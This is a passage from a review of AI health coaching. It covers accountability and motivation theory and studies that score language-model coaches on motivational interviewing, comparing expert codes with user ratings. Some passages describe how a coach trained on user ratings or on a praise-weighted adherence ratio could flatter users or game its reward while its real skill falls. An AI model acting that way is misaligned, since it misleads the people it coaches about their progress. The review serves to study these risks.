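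Even a goal for behaviour can be met without real effort. A target of three logins a week can produce three perfunctory logins, and someone could meet a twenty-minute target by dawdling. Mohr and colleagues suggest tying such targets to something the person values, which for Dana is climbing the hill to her daughter's house. They also warn that people may do less if monitoring feels like surveillance, so the coach should explain why it is checking and make clear that a missed walk carries no penalty.

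Their model also predicts that support can last too long. Once Dana walks reliably, she may think continued checking means the coach wants to control her or doubts she can manage alone. A coach trained to keep conversations going would have no incentive to step back then.

Mohr and colleagues call the model their best guess and say that nobody had tested its components in clinical programmes. They designed it to explain whether people keep using a programme, not whether they keep walking. It also assumes a human coach. They write that automated reminders help, but that human support helps significantly more.

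Later work has not settled whether software can hold someone accountable. In the trial *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?*, people who received phone coaching did not feel significantly more accountable than people who used the website alone, although many participants had dropped out before this was measured and the results favoured coaching. Both groups felt moderately accountable, perhaps because the website included weekly self-monitoring and tailored feedback.

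*Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions* (Kwok, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 studies of programmes with human support. It found that researchers had applied the model inconsistently and paid little explicit attention to the bond with the coach or the coach's legitimacy, so the warm side of supportive accountability has been tested less than the rest of the model.

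### Wanting to walk and having to walk

Self-determination theory, a long-established theory of motivation, explains why accountability is a delicate tool. It distinguishes autonomous motivation, which comes from a person's own interests and values, from controlled motivation, which comes from outside pressure or from guilt. Mohr and colleagues describe a gradient between the two, and Dana could be at any point on it:

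- She walks because her insurer gives her a discount.
- She walks because she would feel ashamed to tell the coach that she hadn't.
- She walks because she wants to get up the hill to her daughter's house.
- She walks because she enjoys being outside after work.

If the discount or the coach is Dana's main reason, the theory predicts that she will probably stop when it goes away. Some evidence supports the theory. *A randomized controlled trial to evaluate self-determination theory for exercise adherence* cites an earlier trial in which a programme based on the theory made smokers' motivation more their own and had the expected effect on abstinence.

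Accountability to a coach gives people an outside reason to act, at least at first. Kwok and colleagues describe a proposed way to avoid this, called autonomous accountability, in which people meet expectations that they endorse themselves. The coach would remind Dana of her own goal and help her track her walks.

Self-determination theory also holds that positive feedback consistently strengthens adults' intrinsic motivation, the motivation to do something for its own sake, as long as the feedback affirms competence and doesn't feel controlling. Rewards such as money can weaken that motivation for tasks people already find interesting. After Dana misses a walk, "You got out on Tuesday after a full day at work" is just as kind as "You're doing really well", but only the first tells her what she did well.

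### What keeps a habit going

The reasons that get someone started may not be the ones that keep them going. Kwasnicka, Dombrowski and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical explanations for maintenance of behaviour change*, reviewed 100 theories and sorted their explanations into five themes:

- motives, such as enjoying the behaviour or being satisfied with its results
- self-regulation, which includes monitoring oneself and coping with setbacks
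- resources, such as energy, which stress and tiredness use up
- habit, when a cue like getting home from work triggers the behaviour automatically
- the social and physical environment.

Theorists have proposed several explanations of how people maintain a behaviour, and some of them conflict. Habit theories predict that walking will take Dana less effort as it becomes automatic, while theories that treat willpower as limited predict that continued effort may wear her down. The review *Physical Activity Maintenance* points out that several of the best-known theories don't define maintenance.

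*Development of a Theoretically Driven mHealth Text Messaging Application* cites research in which more intensive or more frequent treatment delayed relapse but did not substantially improve long-term maintenance, so more coaching is not an obvious way to sustain behaviour.

The difference between starting and continuing a behaviour has been central to the psychologist Alexander Rothman's account since *Toward a theory-based analysis of behavioral maintenance* (2000). In that account, people start because they expect good results, and they continue if they are satisfied with the results they get. Dana began walking in the hope of climbing a hill. A few months later, she may keep going if she thinks better sleep and easier breathing have been worth two evenings a week.

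*Specifying the determinants of the initiation and maintenance of behavior change* (2006) tested whether confidence and satisfaction predicted success among people in a programme to stop smoking. The researchers measured both at the end of the programme and again at two and nine months, and used each measurement to predict who would be smoke-free at the next check, up to month 15. Confidence predicted success among people still getting started, while satisfaction generally predicted it among those already maintaining the change.

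Results for weight are similar. *Satisfaction with Weight Loss* (Baldwin, Rothman and Jeffery, 2009) notes that satisfaction with weight loss predicts keeping the weight off, but that there is little evidence about how people come to feel satisfied. Neither finding proves that satisfaction causes people to maintain a change, because those for whom it is going well have good reason to be satisfied and would probably have continued anyway.

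### Satisfied with the walks or with the coach

This research links maintenance to satisfaction, but in Rothman's account that means satisfaction with the results of the behaviour. A thumbs-up records satisfaction with a reply, so the link is not evidence for training on user ratings. Dana could love her coach and feel that the walks are doing nothing for her, or find the coach irritating and be delighted with how she sleeps.

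A good coach can connect the two by helping her notice results she might otherwise miss, as the reply that mentioned her better sleep after Tuesday's walk did. A flattering coach could try to produce the same satisfaction by telling her she is making wonderful progress when she isn't, but she would still be out of breath on the hill.

Evidence on satisfaction with human coaches is mixed. *Research on Coaching with Motivational Interviewing* (Lanier, Bean and Arnold, 2024) describes a survey of 2,000 people on a meal-replacement programme, in which those who were satisfied with their coach's support, knowledge and time had lost more weight. Losing weight may also make people think better of their coach. In the study of human coaching that Potel and Kumashiro cite, support for the client's autonomy predicted success, but satisfaction with the relationship did not.

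### How hard a goal should be

According to Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory, people perform better with specific, difficult goals than with easy or vague ones, provided they are committed to the goal and able to reach it. On this view, "one walk a week, whenever you feel up to it" is a poor goal because it is both easy and vague.

In the theories of behaviour maintenance that Kwasnicka and colleagues review, people compare what they did with what they intended. If they fall short, they are dissatisfied and either try harder or give up on the goal. If they meet the goal, they are satisfied and have less reason to do more.

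There is still a serious argument for easing Dana's goal, because she is just starting, when confidence may matter most, and succeeding at one walk could help her more than failing at two. The coach can test this with the Vanderbilt programme's confidence rating. If Dana rates her confidence in doing two walks at 4 out of 10, the coach has good reason to shrink the plan, but if she rates it at 8, shrinking the plan would remove a walk she could probably do.

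### Warmth, pressure and the supposed trade-off

Warmth probably helps. Mohr and colleagues note that the bond between client and therapist is an important predictor of outcomes in phone or internet treatment, particularly treatment that teaches skills. Some of the studies that Magill and colleagues pooled also linked a counsellor's empathy to less drinking later, with correlations of −0.28 among 91 people in a programme for college drinkers and −0.24 in a study of 97 people.

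Across all the pooled studies, however, the correlation for empathy was only −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence against warmth, because nearly all the counsellors were warm, with an average empathy score of 4.3 out of 5. Comparing them with each other is little help in predicting the effect of a cold counsellor.

Warmth doesn't always lead patients to talk about changing. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analyses 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. When the therapist affirmed the patient or stressed that the choice was theirs, the patient's next statement was neutral nine times out of ten. The researchers had expected more change talk, meaning statements in favour of change.

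Contrasting warm messages with demanding ones also leaves out how controlling a message is. "I've been so looking forward to hearing about Thursday, and I'll be sad if you missed it" is affectionate, but it works through guilt. "You missed Thursday. Do you want to keep the goal or change it?" is rather cold, but it leaves the choice to Dana. If self-determination theory is right, the affectionate message could do more damage to her motivation over time, even though she might well rate it higher.

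A coach can be warm and expect a lot without being controlling, and coaching of roughly this kind has had some success with exercise. Lanier and colleagues describe a programme of five 20-minute phone sessions that combined motivational interviewing (MI) with cognitive behavioural techniques and led to favourable changes lasting up to nine months. Another study found a modest gain of about ten minutes of walking a day. But optional phone coaching for Swedish transport workers raised motivation only in the short term and produced no health benefits. Lanier and colleagues' survey supplements their own guide to coaching with MI and is not a systematic count of successes and failures. It is also impossible to tell from the results of whole programmes which of a coach's techniques made the difference.

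### Four ways to challenge Dana

A double-sided reflection repeats both sides of what a client has said, such as "Work exhausted you yesterday, and you also slept better after Tuesday's walk." The closest evidence is about questions that ask about both sides. In the medication study, change talk followed these questions 36% of the time and sustain talk 19%. After questions about not taking the medicine, the figures were 8% and 58%.

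Reviewing a missed goal means asking what happened and what would help next time. Theories of relapse distinguish a lapse, such as one missed walk, from a relapse, in which repeated lapses take the person back to the old behaviour. Kwasnicka and colleagues report the hypothesis that planning how to cope with specific obstacles matters more for maintenance than planning when and where to act. Dana might plan to walk for ten minutes before she sits down if she comes home exhausted. A coach that moves straight to reassurance misses the chance to help her make this plan.

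Asking for a commitment means inviting Dana to say what she will do and when. In a 2003 study that Magill and colleagues cite, stronger commitment late in a session predicted success a year after drug treatment. But *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes 54 sessions with homeless adolescents in which commitment language did not predict outcomes, while statements about not wanting or not being able to change strongly predicted less abstinence. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, conclude that some kinds of change talk and sustain talk predict outcomes better than others. A promise the coach has extracted may not be a good sign, even where a spontaneous one is. Magill and colleagues suggest moving on to goals and plans once the client's reasons for changing outweigh the reasons against.

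Raising a goal in steps means asking for a little more after a success. If Dana manages both walks for three weeks, the coach might suggest adding five minutes to one of them and check how confident she feels before setting the new goal.

None of these studies recorded how clients rated individual moves, so the entries about ratings in the table below are guesses, except the one for warnings. In the trial by Song and colleagues, users rated messages about the harms of inactivity lower than messages about the benefits of walking. The last two rows are included for comparison, not as forms of challenge a coach should aim for.

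| Move | Expected immediate rating | Expected later effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-sided reflection | Guess: fairly high, because it uses the client's own words | More change talk than sustain talk. Guess: a small effect on behaviour | Weak for the move itself; many studies link the balance of talk to outcomes, but the correlations are small |
| Reviewing a missed goal | Guess: lower than for reassurance, especially if the client didn't expect the question | Guess: faster recovery from lapses if the client agreed to the review, and less effort if it feels like surveillance | Weak: organisational research and theory, with no test of this move alone |
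| Asking for a commitment | Guess: neutral if the client is ready, low if not | Unclear. Guess: helpful once the client leans towards change | Weak and conflicting, mostly from drug and alcohol counselling |
| Raising a goal in steps | Guess: high after a success, low after a bad week | Guess: more activity as long as the client stays confident | Good for performance on specific tasks, weak for maintenance |
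| Warning or arguing | Low, judging by ratings of exercise messages | More sustain talk and probably worse outcomes | Moderate for the association, weak for cause |
| Easing a goal without a review | Guess: high | Guess: more confidence at first, less activity later | No direct test |

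## How well language-model coaches practise motivational interviewing

Researchers can measure a coach's skill without waiting months to see whether users keep up their new habits. A trained coder reads or listens to a session and scores how closely it follows motivational interviewing (MI). On these scores, language-model coaches do about as well as human beginners and sometimes better, though they often inform or advise where a skilled counsellor would listen. Users' ratings correlate only weakly with the coders' scores.

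### What coders look for

The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, is a system for scoring the counsellor's side of a conversation. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) recommends coding a random 20-minute stretch of a session. Before starting, the coder needs to know what change the conversation is about, such as walking twice a week.

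The coder gives four global ratings from 1 to 5, starting at 3 and moving up or down according to an overall impression.

| Global rating | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | Building on the client's own reasons for changing | Ignoring those reasons, or supplying the coach's own |
| Softening sustain talk | Moving on from the difficulties of changing | Asking for reasons not to change, or dwelling on them |
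| Partnership | Letting the client's ideas shape the session | Acting as the expert and setting the plan |
| Empathy | Grasping what the client means, including what they have left unsaid | Only gathering facts |

Moyers and colleagues tell coders not to confuse empathy with sympathy, warmth or support, so kind words alone should not raise the empathy rating. The reply that told Dana resting was the right call would score poorly on softening sustain talk, which is a client's reasons for staying the same. In one of the manual's examples, a counsellor gets the lowest score for reinforcing those reasons when the client has also given reasons to change.

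The coder also counts what the coach does, giving each complete thought the coach expresses at most one of ten codes: giving information, persuading, persuading with permission, questioning, simple reflection, complex reflection, affirming, seeking collaboration, emphasising autonomy and confronting. A reflection restates something the client has said. A simple reflection adds little to it, while a complex one adds meaning or emphasis.

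A few rules keep the counts conservative. Coders count at most one question and one reflection per turn, even if the coach asks four questions. If they can't decide whether a reflection is simple or complex, they code it as simple, and if they can't decide whether the coach is persuading or giving information, they code it as giving information. Researchers then use the counts to calculate summary scores, such as the number of reflections per question.

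The older Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) dates from 1997. Version 2.0, set out in *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2003), is more detailed than the MITI and also covers the client. Coders use 19 codes for the coach and seven for the client, and they mark whether a client's statement favours or opposes change (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*). They also give global ratings from 1 to 7, starting at 4, for acceptance, empathy, the client's self-exploration and "MI spirit", which means collaborating, drawing out the client's ideas and supporting their autonomy.

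A global rating of 4 is average under MISC 2.0 but good under the MITI. *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, later changed the MISC's global ratings to a five-point scale.

### Four coach lines, coded

The table shows how these rules apply to four invented replies to Dana's message about missing Thursday's walk. A trained coder might disagree with some of the choices.

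| Coach's line | MITI 4.2.1 | MISC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Two walks feel like a lot, and you don't want to lose that good night's sleep. What would help on a day like yesterday?" | Complex reflection; question | Complex reflection; open question |
| "You should walk at lunchtime, because you'll always be too tired after work." | Persuade | Advise without permission |
| "If it's all right to make a suggestion, one walk a week might suit you better. What do you think?" | Persuade with permission; seek collaboration | Advise with permission; open question |
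| "Let's talk next Friday about how Thursday went." | No code | Structure |

The reflection about sleep is complex because it adds something Dana never said, that she would mind losing sleep. The suggestion to walk at lunchtime counts against the coach, even if it might be excellent advice, because the coach didn't ask whether she wanted any.

The coach suggests one walk a week, which halves Dana's goal, without finding out anything about Thursday. Because the coach asked permission, none of the suggestion's codes counts against the coach. A coder could still lower the global ratings if the coach spent the session on Dana's reasons for doing less. The plan to talk next Friday makes Dana accountable for Thursday, but it gets no credit under the MITI because arranging another appointment is "structuring" under the manual, and coders leave structuring uncoded.

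Wording also determines whether a challenge counts as confronting. In one of the manual's examples of confronting, a counsellor tells a client who claimed to eat five pieces of fruit a day that a chart shows two, and adds that it is easy to deceive yourself. A coach with access to Dana's step count could easily make the same mistake, but asking her what she makes of the figures would count as a question.

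### Fidelity above good demonstrations, empathy below nurses

Other scales use ratings from the client instead of a coder. In the Client Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing (CEMI), clients rate how much the counsellor used practices that are part of the method, such as helping them talk about changing. None of the studies discussed here reports CEMI scores, so they provide no direct comparison of coders' and clients' ratings of a chatbot's MI.

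One study used the Consultation and Relational Empathy measure (CARE), a questionnaire that patients use to rate doctors and nurses. It has ten questions worth up to five points each. Some cover whether the practitioner showed interest in the patient as a whole person and helped to make a plan, so CARE is broader than the MITI's empathy rating.

Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, tested a University of Toronto chatbot on 106 smokers, whom they recruited online and paid. Each had one text conversation with it, typically lasting about 19 minutes. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a single long prompt that the team had revised with MI clinicians. A second GPT-4o system coded the transcripts using MISC 2.5. The researchers ran the same system on public demonstrations of good and poor counselling:

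| Average score | Chatbot | Good demonstrations | Poor demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent statements | 98% | 92% | 48% |
| Reflections per question | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Change talk, as a share of client talk for or against change | 59% | 53% | 23% |

Ali and colleagues cite one to two reflections per question as a sign of proficiency, so the chatbot did well on all three measures. But the smokers gave it an average CARE score of 42 out of 50, compared with 46 for nurses in an earlier study. Only 11% gave it full marks, compared with 48% for the nurses. Its weak points included showing interest in the user as a whole person and helping with planning.

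The chatbot's high fidelity scores and mediocre empathy scores come from comparisons with different people. The fidelity scores compare it with demonstrations, many of them probably polished for teaching, and the CARE scores compare it with nurses seeing patients. The study tested only one chatbot, so it can't show whether a more faithful version would have felt more empathetic. Ali and colleagues released the coded transcripts with the smokers' CARE answers, so others could check whether the two scores rise together across conversations. A pattern might be hard to find for MI-consistent statements, because nearly every conversation scored close to 100%.

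Using GPT-4o to grade GPT-4o is also a concern, because the coder could have the same weaknesses as the counsellor. The team compared its codes with those of four people, two of them MI clinicians, on ten transcripts. For the counsellor's statements, Fleiss' kappa across the group was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is respectable, but individual statements could still be miscoded.

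The main outcome, the smokers' confidence that they could quit (on a scale from 0 to 10), rose from 2.8 before the conversation to 4.6 just afterwards and was still 4.5 a week later. About 60% of the smokers gained confidence and roughly one in seven lost some. The importance they placed on quitting rose by half a point, and their readiness to quit did not clearly change.

The study had no control group, and the researchers had mostly chosen people with low confidence. People selected for a low score tend to score higher the next time, even without an intervention. The participants were also paid, and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Some of the 1.7-point rise in confidence is probably real, but the study can't establish how much, and people who feel more confident don't necessarily quit.

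### Three coaches, one expert and 18 users

The study by Shenoi and colleagues is more useful for comparing expert and user scores, because the same people tried three coaches. Their language-model coach, Aimi, runs on Meta's Llama 3.3 and uses several prompts to produce each reply. It identifies which stage of MI the conversation has reached, plans a reply suited to that stage, and then writes it.

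The comparison coaches were a rule-based chatbot, which offered ready-made answers to click on, and a human novice. The novice, a member of the research group, had taken a ten-hour online course and a two-day refresher. Eighteen adults in Singapore chatted by text with each coach for about 20 minutes. An MI expert coded the transcripts using MISC 2.0, and the users rated each session. The figures below are medians.

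| Scored by | Measure | Aimi | Human novice | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Expert | Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Expert | Client change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Expert | MI-consistent behaviour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Expert | Empathy (1–7) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Expert | Overall rating of coach (1–7) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
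| User | Empathy (1–5) | 4 | 4 | 3.25 |
| User | Bond with the coach (1–6) | 4.25 | 4.17 | 3.83 |
| User | Motivation to change (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.5 | 3 |
| User | Quality of language (1–5) | 3.58 | 4 | 3.12 |

The expert's scores differed between the coaches on most measures, whereas the users' ratings showed no statistically significant difference overall. The users may still have felt a difference, since 18 people are too few to rule one out and the rule-based coach had the lowest or joint-lowest median on six of the seven user scales. The expert and the users therefore partly agreed, as both tended to rate the rule-based coach lowest.

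The expert and the users agreed less about Aimi and the novice. The expert scored Aimi clearly higher on change talk and on the share of questions that were open, but users rated neither coach consistently higher. Many users complained about how slowly the novice typed. The novice typically took 38 seconds to reply, compared with five for Aimi, so the novice's ratings partly reflect users' impatience with the wait.

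The most common complaint about Aimi was that it reflected too much. One user said it "repeated my sentences all the time to agree with me". But Aimi made fewer than one reflection per question, which is below the level that Ali and colleagues cite as proficient. Perhaps a paraphrase feels more redundant in a text chat, where the user's words are still on the screen, or perhaps Aimi's reflections were too long. Users also wanted suggestions and disliked having their questions answered with more questions, though motivational interviewing training teaches counsellors to do roughly that.

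Shenoi and colleagues call this a "fidelity-engagement" paradox. The evidence is mostly comments from a small group, but if users give reflections lower ratings, training on those ratings could make the coach worse at motivational interviewing while its approval rises.

The study has other limits. Only one expert coded the transcripts, so nobody knows whether another would have agreed. The order of the three coaches was not fully balanced, and all the users were 40 or younger. The figures for change talk should be read with particular care, because people using the rule-based coach could only choose from answers that its designers had written. All the users played an inactive person, although 12 of the 18 already met physical activity guidelines.

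### Advice that users did not mind

Jörke and colleagues had 16 people talk to GPTCoach about their own physical activity. All but one said they wanted to be more active, and the chatbot had access to three months of data from their phones or watches. Six trained coders scored the conversations using the MITI, with three coders independently scoring each transcript, which is the most careful coding in any of these studies.

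The coders found no confronting, and users praised GPTCoach's tone, rating it an average of 4.8 out of 5 for making them feel supported and 4.5 for empathy. But persuading without permission made up 6.7% of all codes, mostly later in the conversation, when GPTCoach turned to advice. Users still mostly disagreed that the advice was unsolicited, with an average of 1.8 out of 5, and several wanted it to be more specific.

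The two kinds of score agreed on tone but differed on advice. The users' ratings may have been reasonable by their own standards, since people who sign up to talk with a health coach expect some advice. But users rated only one coach, so the study can't establish whether they would have preferred one that followed motivational interviewing more closely.

At least one user found GPTCoach's questions "a little rapid fire", and the coders thought it fell back on questions when it could have reflected. Questions made up 32.9% of the codes and reflections 4.2%, or about eight questions for every reflection. GPTCoach asked more questions than these figures show, because it sometimes put several in one message and the MITI counts only one.

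The imbalance was already present in the strategies GPTCoach chose before writing each turn. It chose "question" 65.7% of the time and "reflect" 1.4%. It chose "raise concern", the strategy closest to a challenge, about once in 300 turns. That is very low even for a first meeting, where there is little to challenge because the client has not yet agreed to anything.

### Faults that coders found

Unrequested advice is the best-documented fault. Jörke and colleagues also compared GPTCoach with plain GPT-4, which lacked the extra prompting steps, on 160 simulated messages about obstacles to exercise. A coder who did not know which system wrote each reply found persuasion without permission in 43.1% of plain GPT-4's replies and 8.1% of GPTCoach's. Plain GPT-4 asked a question in 20% of its replies, and GPTCoach in 98.1%.

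The coders found that GPTCoach tended to answer change talk (a client's own statements in favour of changing) with encouragement or advice instead of asking the client to say more. One experienced coder compared it to a counsellor still in training. Jörke and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training models to answer single questions, including training on people's preferences. A reply that solves the problem looks helpful to someone judging it in isolation, but in motivational interviewing it can deprive the client of the chance to work out a solution.

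A Peking University study, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found similar problems in models trained specifically for MI. The team used GPT-4 to rewrite 2,000 Chinese counselling conversations in the style of MI, then trained three small open models on them. Two researchers played clients in ten conversations with each model. Two graduate students used MITI 4.2.1 to code these 30 conversations and another 30 with human counsellors, which the team had translated from English.

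| Average per conversation | Three models | Human counsellors |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 17–19 | 58 |
| Giving information | 3.2–4.5 | 1.1 |
| Persuading without permission | 2.3–3.8 | 1.6 |
| Affirming | 3.4–4.4 | 3.3 |
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 24–31% | 37% |
| Reflections per question | 1.1–1.3 | 1.4 |

The gap in persuading is larger than it looks because the conversations with the models were much shorter. Per exchange, the models persuaded roughly five to eight times as often as the human counsellors. The models' turns were also about twice as long, so per word they persuaded roughly two to four times as often. The differences in reflections are less certain because the human conversations varied widely.

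The human benchmark is doubtful. Hu and colleagues call the human conversations real MI, but Ali and colleagues describe the same dataset as a collection of demonstrations. The coders were also newly trained. On four practice conversations, their global ratings correlated at 0.84 with each other but at only about 0.65 with the official scores, so they may have shared some mistaken ideas about what to look for. The coders then gave one model exactly 4 on every global rating in all ten conversations. Because researchers played the clients, there are no user scores to compare with the coders' ratings.

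Wordiness is another recurring fault. GPTCoach's messages were two to three times as long as the users', and its coders noted that it talked more than the client, although motivational interviewing calls for the reverse. The clinicians who reviewed early drafts of the Toronto chatbot also found it wordy and too quick to bring up smoking. They added instructions to build rapport first and to delay planning until the client was giving fewer reasons not to change.

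Coders did not single out excessive praise as a fault in any of these studies, although one GPTCoach user complained of being "affirmed quite a few times". Hu and colleagues' models affirmed slightly more than the human counsellors in much shorter conversations. The complaint about stock reflections came from Aimi's users, not the expert.

### How praise can hide persuasion

Despite all that persuading, Hu and colleagues' models matched the human counsellors on overall MI adherence, with 72 to 78% compared with 73%. Their formula explains how:

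adherence = (affirming + seeking collaboration + emphasising autonomy) / (the same three + persuading + confronting)

If a coach persuades Dana twice without permission, affirms her twice, and does nothing else that the formula counts, its adherence is 2/4, or 50%. If it affirms her six times and still persuades her twice without permission, its adherence is 6/8, or 75%. The MITI manual keeps the good and bad totals separate, and Hu and colleagues combined them only to compare conversations of different lengths. But if the ratio were used as a training reward, a coach could earn a higher reward by praising people more, even if it persuaded them without permission just as often.

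Percentages of MI-consistent behaviour are hard to compare because studies differ in what they count as consistent. Shenoi and colleagues write that 93.3% of GPTCoach's statements were MI-consistent, but Jörke and colleagues put only 62.2% of the codes in that category. The 31.1-point difference was giving information, which Jörke and colleagues treated as neutral. Ali and colleagues counted every question as consistent, including closed ones, although they expect this made little difference.

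Results also depend on the coder. When Jörke and colleagues had a language model code the GPTCoach conversations using the MISC, it labelled 15.9% of them inconsistent with motivational interviewing, more than twice the figure from human coders using the MITI.

A high percentage mostly means that the coach avoided arguing and giving unrequested advice. The rule-based system compared with Aimi avoided both by following a fixed script. Its median score was 100%, but the expert gave it the lowest overall rating. The global ratings and the share of complex reflections measure skill better, though they depend more on the coder's judgement.

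### What a fidelity score leaves out

Someone playing an inactive person can easily agree to walk more, because they have no real habit to give up and no personal reason to change. Their change talk is therefore weak evidence of what a coach could draw out of Dana, which limits the evidence on both Aimi and the Chinese models. The problem extends beyond MI. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* (Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies, of which seven were simulations, three involved real users and only one measured a clinical outcome.

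All four fidelity studies also tested single sessions, so they didn't measure whether a coach can remember what the client agreed to, notice when the client repeats an excuse, or judge whether to keep a goal or change it. A coach needs these skills by the tenth conversation, but it can do well in the first by being curious and polite.

Even with ten sessions to code, a coach would gain little on the MITI by remembering earlier ones. Suppose one coach opens Friday's session with "How did Thursday's walk go?" and another, which has forgotten about the walk, opens with "How has your week been?" Each gets one question code. The coder knows that the conversation is about walking but doesn't need to know what Dana promised last time, so forgetting doesn't lower the second coach's counts. If the first coach then asks several more factual questions, such as how far Dana walked and when, its partnership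 rating may even fall.

This is reasonable because the manual is meant to measure MI, and a counsellor can practise MI well without ever seeing the client again. Accountability is a separate part of coaching. To measure it, a study would need to record each commitment and check whether the coach came back to it.

Aimi has a step that might help with such a test. If a user starts to doubt a goal while planning, the software returns to exploring their reasons for change before planning anything new. Shenoi and colleagues suggest connecting a future version to a wearable, so that it could do the same when someone misses a planned walk. No user in their study had a walk planned from a previous week.

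## Which coaches users prefer, and where experts disagree

In a Google study, users preferred coaches that asked a few questions and then gave specific advice, and they disliked one that kept asking questions. Experts who read the conversations saw larger differences in quality than users did. The experts agreed with users least about motivational interviewing (MI).

### Five coaches and 31 users

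In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 11 sleep, fitness and life coaches and sorted their advice into substance and style. Substance covers understanding the client's goal and circumstances, giving relevant recommendations and adjusting them to feedback. Style covers tone and delivery, and here also includes active listening and empowering the client.

The team then built five coaches on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by prompting alone. The directive coach had a short instruction to be a helpful, concise health assistant, and it tended to give advice straight away. Each of the other four combined a set of coaching instructions with a way of steering the conversation:

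- "Base" instructions describe a well-meaning but untrained coach who asks questions in a casual tone and avoids over-probing.
- "Expert" instructions tell the coach to find out the user's goal, reasons and constraints, to paraphrase, and to make the user feel heard and validated.
- Interrogative steering adds a step that looks for reasons to ask a follow-up question.
- Facilitative steering adds a step that recognises when the conversation has reached its end and closes it with a summary.

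Each of the 31 users picked a concern, such as too much screen time or poor sleep under stress, and discussed it with all five coaches in random order, for a total of 155 conversations. Users then ranked the coaches overall and on particular qualities. The table shows how often each coach came first or second. By chance, a coach would do so 40% of the time.

| Coach | Overall | Substance (average) | Style (average) | Typical words per reply |
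|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-facilitative | 61% | 66% | 44% | 71 |
| Base-facilitative | 58% | 52% | 57% | 65 |
| Directive | 42% | 44% | 45% | 44 |
| Base-interrogative | 35% | 32% | 39% | 35 |
| Expert-interrogative | 3% | 7% | 14% | 41 |

A facilitative coach was the first choice of 67.7% of users, with 41.9% choosing the expert version and 25.8% the base version. (One passage in the paper swaps the overall scores of the two interrogative coaches, but its other results put the expert version last.)

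Asking too many questions was probably part of the problem. One user complained that an interrogative coach had drifted off topic and had to be brought back. But the interrogative coaches also lacked the step for ending a conversation. In one published example, the expert-interrogative coach gave its advice, repeated most of it when the user agreed, and added more after the user said thanks. Users abandoned 58% and 71% of their conversations with the two interrogative coaches, compared with 26% for the directive coach and under 20% for the facilitative ones. A coach that asked as many questions but had a step for ending the conversation might have done better.

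The directive coach was the first choice of 29.2% of users with at least moderate chatbot experience and of nobody with less. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that familiarity with chatbots explains the difference. Judging from these percentages, though, only seven users had less experience, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

Srinivas and colleagues conclude that substance matters more than style, because the order of the coaches on substance matches their overall order. Users may instead have ranked the coaches they liked highly on everything. The expert-interrogative coach came last for encouragement and empathy, even though its instructions emphasised both. But users did make some distinctions, ranking the expert-facilitative coach well below its base version for conciseness and encouragement while still preferring it overall.

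### What went with satisfaction

After each conversation, users rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were and how much they agreed with each of 19 statements about the coach. Srinivas and colleagues used 13 of the statements to predict satisfaction in a regression that accounted for some users giving higher ratings than others. Each coefficient is the difference in satisfaction associated with one more point of agreement with a statement, with the other answers held constant.

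| Statement about the coach | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Had a realistic and engaging personality | +0.22 |
| Handled my feedback well | +0.21 |
| Helped me feel confident about changing | +0.16 |
| Helped me understand and frame my goals | +0.15 |
| Failed to recognise many of my inputs | −0.11 |
| Helped me explore the motivation behind my goal | −0.15 |

The last result seems to count against motivational interviewing, which relies on such questions. Srinivas and colleagues think one unpopular coach may explain the result. Some users praised the expert-interrogative coach for asking about motivation but were dissatisfied with it overall. This explanation is plausible because the expert-facilitative coach was also told to ask why, and it ranked first. The regression can't confirm the explanation because it has no term for which coach the user was rating.

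The coefficient also doesn't mean that people dislike being asked why. Suppose a coach asks Dana about the hill to her daughter's house, and as a result she rates the coach two points higher on both exploring her motivation and building her confidence. The regression predicts almost no change in her satisfaction, because the coefficients for motivation (−0.30) and confidence (+0.31) nearly cancel out.

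The regression also cannot establish that personality matters more than useful advice. Srinivas and colleagues removed statements that overlapped heavily with others, and the six statements missing from the results include the one about whether replies were useful, appropriate and informative.

### Users, experts and an automatic rater

Three of the 11 professional coaches and another Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated the 155 transcripts on the same statements. The table shows their agreement as intraclass correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. Srinivas and colleagues call anything above 0.4 fair. The MI questions came from the CEMI client questionnaire.

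| Questions about | Users and experts | Users and automatic rater | Experts and automatic rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Working relationship | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Motivational interviewing | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

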